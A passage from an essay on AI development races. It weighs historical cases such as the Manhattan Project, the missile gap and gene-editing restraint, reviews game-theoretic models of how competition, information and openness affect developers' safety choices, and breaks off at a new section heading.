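This history offers evidence both for and against step 3. The United States built the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. But the scientists had started because they feared a German bomb, and Germany never built one, even though it had excellent physicists and a war to win. The case for entering a race depends on *q*, the probability that the careless party builds anyway. Many of the scientists thought *q* was close to 1, but by mid-1942 the probability that Germany would build a bomb in time to affect the war was close to zero.

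They could not have known this in 1939, and Belfield accepts that starting the project was defensible on the evidence they had. A commenter on his essay goes further, arguing that even an uncertain prospect of a Nazi monopoly was bad enough to justify the effort. That argument defends the original decision well, but it rests on how bad the outcome would have been, not on whether it was inevitable. It also doesn't explain why so few people reconsidered when better information arrived.

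Belfield suggests that the American effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, because the US government would have found such spending hard to justify in peacetime and Soviet scientists relied heavily on espionage. This is a guess about what would have happened without that effort. Ord (2022), who studied the bomb's development, warns that the process was complex and partly random, and might not turn out the same way twice. His warning applies equally to Belfield's guess and to the claim that the bomb proves technologies arrive on schedule.

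### The missile gap

The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, this time about the Soviet Union, which had already shown it could build an intercontinental missile. It successfully tested one in August 1957, more than a year before the United States did. That November, a month after the launch of Sputnik, the Gaither Report warned the American government of a "missile gap". By Ellsberg's account, the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the decade.

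In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the actual number at four, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg, who had spent years at the RAND Corporation working on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack, realised that Khrushchev had passed up the only period in which he could have gained a decisive advantage. The United States had been rushing to build missiles, largely in answer to a Soviet fleet that did not exist. Belfield describes a similar error over bombers. In the mid-1950s, American estimates ran to hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had 30 of the main type in 1956, and the United States built its own fleet up to more than 2,500.

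These examples show that a mistaken belief in a race can produce real weapons, but not that such beliefs are usually mistaken. Belfield says he chose them as cautionary tales rather than as a representative sample. Governments have underestimated their rivals too. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four.

AI developers know more about one another than the American government knew about Germany in 1941. They can use their competitors' products and inspect the models that open-weight developers release, and it is public knowledge that several companies are trying to build AGI. But they can't observe how strong their competitors' unreleased models are, or what a competitor would do if they slowed down. The argument from inevitability requires knowing how competitors would respond to a slowdown.

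### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the American government tried to find out how much of the information needed to design a nuclear bomb was already public. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, has released papers on it. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a bomb with a "militarily significant" yield. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

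The three could use only published literature and unclassified help, including time on the laboratory's computers. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing, so that no expert could give anything away by their expression. They chose to design a plutonium implosion bomb, which uses precisely shaped explosives to squeeze the metal, partly because it was a more interesting problem than the simpler uranium design used at Hiroshima. They completed their final draft report in December 1966, after three person-years of work, and carried out a "hypothetical test" in April 1967.

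It is uncertain how well their bomb would have worked. Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at Livermore, had told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was sceptical and suspected a yield of a few kilotons at most. Government reviewers had blacked out the conclusions, but according to legible fragments of an internal critique, Livermore's calculations differed from two of the designers' figures, and confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The Nuclear Museum also treats the question as unresolved. The documents released in 2025 make it seem more likely that the bomb would have worked, because a State Department notice called the design workable and Frank, introducing the official briefings, described the experiment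 as a success. However, nobody without access to classified material can check the calculations.

A design on paper also leaves out most of the work. An appendix to the experiment's report estimated that a reactor and processing plants to make 50 kilograms of plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, including wages for several hundred people and the cost of 100 tons of uranium. Wellerstein points out that someone would then have to cast the explosives, machine the parts and assemble the bomb without being killed. Frank thought that understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints. He also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

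For AI, the nearest counterpart to plutonium is compute. The comparison fails for open-weight models, which people can download already trained. But a system more capable than any that exists has no weights to download yet, so whoever builds it first has to pay for the computing infrastructure to train it, much as a bomb program had to pay for a reactor to make plutonium.

### Where people have held back

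Many more countries could have built nuclear weapons than did. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. Sweden and South Korea abandoned weapons programmes, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Governments had at least as strong an incentive to build these weapons as they have to lead in AI, because national survival was at stake. It took alliances, inspections and heavy pressure from the existing nuclear powers to limit the number of builders, and some countries still built the weapons.

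Heritable gene editing shows how much restraint is possible when a technique is cheap and well known. Biologists described the CRISPR editing tool in 2012, and many laboratories can use it. A change to an embryo's genes affects the resulting child's whole body, and the child can pass it on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from his experiment was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. No rush of imitators followed, although American start-ups have since raised money for research on embryo editing.

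He's experiment complicates both sides of the argument. Taken literally, the claim that "someone will do it" came true within six years, despite a broad consensus among scientists against it, but his experiment didn't start a race. For AI, much depends on how much damage a single builder can do. One uncontrolled AGI might endanger the rest of humanity in a way that three edited children don't, so near-universal restraint could be enough for gene editing but not for AGI. On the other hand, He needed only a small team and embryos from willing couples, while a frontier AI developer needs enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide.

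The incentives also differ. Couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can often avoid it by screening embryos, so few couples need gene editing. A government that hoped for a cleverer population would have to wait a generation to see any benefit, whereas an AI company can sell a better model within months.

Human cloning is weaker evidence still. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a laboratory in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Many countries forbid human cloning, but there is also little to gain from it, because a clone would be a baby like any other and the attempt would carry a high risk of failed pregnancies. Since few people wanted to clone humans, the fact that nobody seems to have done it is almost no evidence about whether people would hold back from building AI.

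Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, collected more examples in a 2022 essay on slowing AI down. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. She also lists geoengineering, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This would probably cool the planet at a cost many governments could afford, but none has done it on a large scale. These cases show that people can leave a very valuable technology unused. However, most of the value would have gone to the public. A vaccine maker might have earned a modest profit, and a country that cooled the planet would have shared the benefit with everyone and been blamed for the next drought. An AI developer, by contrast, expects to keep a large part of the gain.

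Biological weapons are a closer match, because states wanted them for their security. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, cites them, along with nuclear testing and human cloning, as evidence that humanity can refuse a dangerous technology, while granting that the analogies are imperfect. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but he may have given up little, since the United States had nuclear weapons and germs are hard to aim. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so it broke the treaty itself and secretly built the largest such programme in history.

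The difference in incentives is therefore a serious objection to most of these comparisons. Restraint has been easiest when the gain from going ahead was small, distant or shared with everyone. AI developers gain quickly and at every step, and investors were already putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI in 2025. Developers also don't need to make a single decision to build AGI, like Roosevelt's decision to build the atomic bomb, because they can reach it through a series of products that each make commercial sense.

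Still, incentives depend partly on what people believe. In a reply to Sharpe, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction would also kill the developers and destroy their investors' money. He thinks companies continue because they judge the risk worth taking, and that others disagree with them about the facts. If so, convincing evidence of danger would reduce the incentive, much as Heisenberg's uncertainty about the atmosphere gave Germany one more reason to hold back. His argument is weaker for smaller disasters, where a company could keep the revenue while others suffered most of the harm.

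### Which kind of inevitability

History best supports the claim that someone will eventually build advanced AI if research continues and nobody maintains a worldwide halt. It is hard to name an important capability that many powerful parties wanted and knew how to obtain, but that all of them have gone without. Even this evidence is limited, because most techniques people have resisted have been feasible for only a few decades.

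The claim that someone will build it soon has much less support. The atomic bomb was ready in 1945 because a government at war chose to pay for it, and Bostrom's conjecture includes no dates. Current spending is a better reason to expect AGI soon, but companies and governments could choose to cut it.

The AI industry provides the best evidence for the claim that someone will build AGI whatever a particular developer does. Several well-funded companies in the United States and China are already trying, so if any one of them closed, the others would very probably continue. The scientists who feared a German bomb never had evidence that good. But the industry evidence doesn't show that development would continue under a halt that bound all the companies.

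The history of technology gives the least support to the claim that developers must race. Germany gave up trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942 without the Americans noticing, and the Soviet Union later chose not to build the missiles that the United States was hurrying to match. In both cases, Americans who were sure that the other side was racing did much of the racing.

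## When does competition make developers take more risk?

Models from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, show how competition can lead AI developers to take risks that none of them would take alone. The models disagree about whether developers take less risk when they have fewer competitors, or when they know how far ahead those competitors are. A similar question arises about the late 1950s, when the United States raced against a Soviet missile fleet that did not exist. The two sides might have held back if each had known what the other was doing, or they might have raced anyway.

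### Two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or to restrain themselves. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither developer would gain by changing only its own choice. Both may prefer another outcome, but neither can reach it alone. In the tables below, higher numbers are better and A's payoff comes first.

The first table shows a prisoner's dilemma.

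| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is best for A whatever B does, because A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same holds for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. Trust doesn't help, since A would race even if it knew B would hold back.

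An assurance game, also called a stag hunt, looks almost the same.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone, so there are two equilibria. Both developers restrain themselves or both race, and in either case a developer that switched alone would do worse. A's best choice depends on *p*, the probability that B restrains itself. A's average payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing, so restraint is better when *p* is more than 2/3. A developer that puts the probability at 60 per cent will race, even though it would rather that nobody did. In an assurance game, then, a mistaken belief about a competitor is enough to start a race, and better information could prevent one.

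People who think that AI developers cannot stop usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, argues that this is wrong for anyone who takes the danger seriously. If nobody builds AGI, both sides get nothing. A side that builds it gains *W*, unless it loses control of the system, which happens with probability *d* and harms everyone by *D*. The expected value of building alone is therefore (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this value is positive and an assurance game if it is negative. The value changes sign at *d* = *W*/(*W* + *D*), so if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is an assurance game once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, because it arises only if the other side builds.

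The post treats restraint as feasible when *d* is above the crossover, but just above it a developer must trust its competitor a great deal. If the winner takes from the loser as much as it gains, as the post assumes, restraint is the better choice only if *p* is more than (1 − *d*)*W*/(*dD*). With disaster still nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that puts *d* at 12 per cent must be 81 per cent sure that its competitor will hold back, while one that puts *d* at 20 per cent needs to be only 44 per cent sure. Developers also disagree about *d*. One that puts it at 5 per cent will race whatever the others do, and once it races, even a developer that puts *d* at 20 per cent does better by racing too. The post cites heads of leading companies who put the probability of disaster at 10 per cent or more, but a single influential sceptic could undo any agreement those estimates made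 possible.

### When safety costs speed

In both games the danger is fixed, and developers choose only whether to build. In practice they also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres its model on that choice, and much later work has tried to improve the model.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ* with every value equally likely. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and only its system matters. That system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster).

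The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, that extra point makes up for only a tenth of the range of skill. If *μ* is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats even the most skilled team that takes all of them.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this, because groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*.

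- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its system is now less likely to work by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, they are less careful when there are more teams (*n*) or more enmity (*e*), and more careful when skill matters more (*μ*). Five teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

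If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, since they have little hope of winning otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk depends on the leader's margin over the second team, *Δ*. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, and its prize is then worth about *s* − *Δ*. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the second team gains by overtaking only if *s* − *Δ* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *Δ*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose safety up to *Δ*/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. The full results are below, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1.

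| What each team knows | Safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability, *x* | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *μ* < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e* for the leader | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |

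### Does it help to know where competitors stand?

Armstrong and colleagues used these formulas to reach the surprising conclusion that information makes the race more dangerous. Take two teams with full enmity and *μ* = 2. If they know neither team's capability, *en* is also 2, so both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, *k* is 2 and the risk is 4/(3 × 4), or a third. If both know both capabilities, the risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 41.7 per cent.

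But public information is not always worse than private. Halve both the enmity and *μ*, and the order changes.

| What each team knows | *n* = 2, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *n* = 2, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 41.7% |

In the right-hand column, *k* is 1.5, so a team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above 1/1.5, or 0.67, even at the highest possible capability. When capabilities are public, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more, as happens in a quarter of races, can be completely safe. Teams are still safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own, but developers can hardly choose that condition once they have tested their own systems.

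Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced the information result to two strong assumptions in the original model. The first is that even the smallest advantage guarantees a win, which gives two teams that learn they are level a strong incentive to cut corners. They found that when a small advantage only improves the odds of winning, public information is often safer than private, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The second assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems can also do harm, the race becomes more dangerous, because weaker teams cut more corners and each team has a reason to leave safety to the others.

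Armstrong and colleagues left out much else. In their model, every team can make its AGI completely safe if it is willing to go slower, which is optimistic, since nobody may know how to do that at any speed. Only the order of finishing matters, so a race that brings AGI forward by ten years does no harm in itself. All teams have the same enmity and agree about the danger, and people outside the race don't count. Teams cannot drop out, share their safety research or make agreements. Perhaps most importantly, each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do.

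*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows such responses. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm can race, which means going at top speed, or pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does and carries no risk.

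In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant *λ* a year whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. A firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its competitor's lowers them at a rate *β*. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, less the risk *λ*. If both pace, progressing at a fraction *g* of top speed, profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). So both firms prefer that both pace once *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). But a firm that slows down while its competitor races gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, so racing remains an equilibrium until *λ* exceeds that larger amount.

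As an invented example, suppose *α* is 40 per cent a year, *β* is 20 per cent and *g* is one half. If the risk is below 10 per cent a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 10 and 20 per cent, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other, as in the assurance game. Above 20 per cent, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing regardless is not. The firms count only their own lost profits in this calculation. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at lower levels of risk.

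Here, information about competitors makes the race safer. If firms keep new models hidden before release, one of them can build a lead before the other notices and responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing may then work only if the delay is short enough. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, teams can use what they learn about each other only to decide how many corners to cut. AI developers release models every few months and watch one another closely, so their present situation seems closer to the case in which firms can respond. Armstrong's result may fit better near the end of the race, when a developer expects it to be over before anyone can react.

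### Racing for a prize with negative value

A developer may race to build AGI even if it would rather nobody built it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building AGI safely is worth 1 to the company that does it, that a catastrophe is worth −10 to every company, and that whoever builds AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, compared with 0 if nobody builds AGI. But if a competitor is certain to build it, a company that stays out still faces the risk of catastrophe, and its expected value is −2. If the company enters and has an even chance of winning, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 2, or −1.6. It therefore enters, although both companies would be better off if neither did.

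In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical threshold, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it, but the firms race anyway. The threshold is theoretical, and nobody has measured whether the present industry is above it.

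Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. The model may also explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. A rule that binds every company would relieve competitive pressure that they cannot escape alone.

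*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar result, a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as quickly as possible despite an expected loss. This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that greater danger favours restraint. The difference probably depends on whether a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. In the example above, if a competitor will build AGI with the same 20 per cent risk, a company faces the same chance of catastrophe whether it enters or not. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would increase the company's expected loss but would not change its decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger, at least until its competitor catches up, so it has a stronger reason to slow down when the danger is worse.

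This makes it very important whether the leading developers believe their own restraint would change anything. A company that believes it wouldn't has no reason to respond to evidence of greater danger, even if it fully accepts the evidence.

### Are more competitors worse?

In Armstrong's model, adding teams makes a race more dangerous if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or if every team knows them all. If each team knows only its own, adding teams can make the race safer. For example, when *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 6, skill matters far more than cutting corners, and going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four competitors than against one. If capabilities are public, with *e* and *μ* unchanged, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 8.1 to 18.7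 per cent, because the best two of five teams are likely to be close in capability.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers who imitate whichever strategy earns most, and found that having more teams widens the range of risks at which developers act unsafely to their collective detriment. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but may lose everything in a setback. When the final prize is near and much larger than the income along the way, developers are better off all safe than all unsafe if the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads only if it is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them is a "dilemma zone", where developers tend to become unsafe although all would gain from safety. The zone grows with more teams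 because it becomes more likely that at least one is reckless and wins. When the prize is a long way off, steady income matters more and safe strategies usually do well, so the belief that AGI is near may be dangerous in itself.

These results assume that every developer competes equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found in simulations that unsafe behaviour was much less common when a few developers had many more connections than the rest.

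*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that a single developer would be fairly careful and that two is the worst number of competitors, as long as players value winning less than they fear catastrophe. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion that more firms mean more danger, which comes from a model Polborn helped to write a year later. In the 2025 model, all players finish with a working technology and compete for a prize. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger, but the least restrained player determines everyone's risk of catastrophe. The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. It falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten, because with many competitors a small advantage rarely decides who wins.

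The two models assume different prizes. If the first company to reach AGI takes everything, the 2026 model fits better, and adding companies makes them all hurry more. If several companies will share the market in proportion to the strength of their systems, the 2025 model may be closer. In that model's equilibrium, all companies loosen their restrictions to the same level, and only the preferences of the most reckless company determine which levels can last. A company that stays stricter than its competitors gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

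*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantages of moving first can lead competing firms to deploy AI too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long in order to learn from a competitor's experience.

#### The price of merging

Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge to reduce competition. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that combining all Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good.

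The main drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and would probably become closely tied to the American government. A small group might find it easier to give the systems secret loyalties and use them to seize power. Forethought doubts that rules would restrain the project as well as competitors would, because the project could ignore the rules once it was powerful enough.

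Merging might not end the race either. By pooling its chips, the United States could lengthen its lead over China and later use part of that lead to work on safety. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a government that had created a national project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. The effect on security is uncertain too, because one project would be easier to guard than several but more tempting to attack. A merger would also end whatever useful competition there is over safety, such as companies checking each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible. Forethought makes these arguments with little confidence. None of the game-theoretic models above includes the risk that the winner abuses its power, so none can show that a merger would make the world safer overall.

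### How people behave in a race

In the models, developers either calculate their best response or copy whoever does well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed it. Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing the other. In every round, both chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round, for an average length of nine rounds.

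The player who had gone further won 100 units, or the two shared the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including earnings from earlier rounds. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe as often as those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The scoring may explain the first failure. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win, and it carries a setback risk of only 10 per cent even when the maximum is 90. Its expected payoff is about 99 units when the maximum is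 90 per cent and about 103 when it is 60, against 59 for always choosing Safe. The two groups therefore had almost the same incentive to choose Unsafe once. The researchers later added a group facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Judging by the sign of the reported statistics, this group chose Unsafe more often than the others, although a caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after their predictions had failed. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That effect was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. In a simpler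 analysis, though, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. It is therefore plausible that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the experiment does not establish it.

The evidence that players respond to each other is much firmer. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. People in an assurance game would behave this way if they took a competitor's last move as a sign of its next one.

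Still, the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because every participant had a competitor. A setback also hurt only the participant who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe caused by AGI would hurt everyone. Real developers could therefore be more reckless than the participants, since they would bear only part of the harm from their choices.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game with two to five players. The models did not share a common strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how human developers would behave.

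## Does sharing research make a race more dangerous?

Whether sharing research makes a race more dangerous depends on what developers share and when. A leader that publishes its methods helps its competitors catch up, and in several models of AI races, teams that know they are level take more risks than teams that know they are far apart. But publishing also lets outsiders look for mistakes, and some information, such as a developer's plans, does little to help anyone catch up.

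### What developers can share

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, distinguishes technical information, such as research papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as a developer's goals, its forecasts and who sits on its ethics board. Krakovna considers papers and data less dangerous to share than code, because a working program is hard to rebuild from a paper alone.

Model weights now matter more than code. Releasing them gives competitors a finished system but not the method for building a better one, whereas publishing a paper does roughly the opposite.

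Safety methods are technical too, but they mainly help a developer control a system rather than strengthen it. The distinction isn't sharp, since training on human ratings makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell. Competitors can learn from test results how strong a system is, but not how its developer built it.

### Why shared algorithms make it harder to stop

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined what would happen if developers published their code, algorithms and scientific insights as promptly as they could. His main worry was that more developers would probably be close to the frontier when somebody was about to build a superintelligent system. A developer can be ahead because it has better algorithms, more compute or better data, and if everybody has the same algorithms, only differences in compute and data remain.

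A leader in such a close race loses the option of pausing. In Bostrom's example, a developer has a working system but needs another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. It could not have done this work earlier, because the control method depends on the details of the finished system. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a two-month lead will be overtaken before it is halfway through, perhaps by a competitor that skips the work altogether. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one is to skip it.

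The leader also loses the option of using a safer but weaker system. If a safe version ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a long lead could use the safe version for a while as it looked for a better control method or negotiated a worldwide agreement against the unsafe version. In a close race, a competitor using the unsafe version would overtake the developer.

Bostrom thought openness would probably speed up AI research, leaving less time to prepare, but he expected this effect to be modest. Openness could even slow research if a law or a strong custom forced companies to publish, because they would have less reason to pay for discoveries they could not profit from.

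Followers are only a few months behind, so the leader has already largely lost the option of pausing for six months. The race became this close after the leading American companies had stopped publishing most of their methods, so secrecy about methods has evidently not been enough to give any of them a long lead. Bostrom may be right that full openness would make the race even closer, but keeping research secret does not restore the lead that his example requires.

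### Who gains from openness?

The main political argument for openness is that it makes it harder for one small group to take control of the future. OpenAI's founders made this argument when they started it, and Bostrom agreed that openness would make such control less likely. He was much less sure whether openness would favour small groups or already powerful governments and large companies.

If everyone has the algorithms, influence depends more on compute, which favours existing powers because money can buy compute and governments can partly control it. But openness also removes an advantage of large research groups, an advantage that Bostrom illustrated with a deliberately simple model. Suppose building AI takes *k* key ideas and a lone researcher has probability *p* of finding any given idea in the time available. The researcher finds all *k* with probability *p*ᵏ. A group of *n* researchers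 finds any given idea with probability *q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and all *k* with probability *q*ᵏ.

Suppose there are five key ideas, and each researcher has a 10 per cent chance (*p*) of finding each one. If everyone keeps their findings secret, a group of ten has about a 12 per cent chance of finding all five, and a lone researcher has a chance of one in 100,000. If four of the ideas are already public, the chances are 65 and 10 per cent, so the group's advantage falls from more than 11,000-fold to 6.5-fold. Openness therefore helps small groups when one missing idea is the only obstacle, and it helps existing powers when hardware is the obstacle. Since a frontier training run now costs far more than a small group can afford, publishing algorithms today probably helps wealthy companies and states more. A discovery that greatly reduced the compute needed could reverse this.

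Bostrom also saw drawbacks in spreading control more widely. If developers all copy the same code, their systems may share the same flaw, which would undermine some people's hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. More independent owners would also find it harder to agree on worldwide limits. If a future technology made attack much easier than defence, everyone's safety would depend on every owner choosing not to attack.

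Openness also lets outsiders work on safety. They could work on making systems more powerful too, so this is an advantage only if their help improves safety more than it improves capability. Bostrom gave two reasons to think it does. Developers can easily see whether their system performs well, but they can more easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe, so outside opinions are more useful on safety. Outsiders may also care more about the public good, because they do not profit from the product. The second reason does not apply to an exceptionally altruistic developer, whose own staff would be more careful than outsiders, but Bostrom noted that most groups will probably think they are exceptionally altruistic.

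Released weights make some of this outside work possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that access to the weights lets more researchers evaluate a model and test it for vulnerabilities, though they may not find its flaws.

If the dangerous stage of AI is still many years away, publishing research now does little to make the final race closer, because the research would have spread by then anyway. A developer could therefore publish freely at first and stop later. OpenAI, which began with openness as part of its identity, did this. But competitors who know that a developer can stop publishing have no reason to trust that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, and building that trust was one of the main reasons for openness.

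### When it helps to know who is ahead

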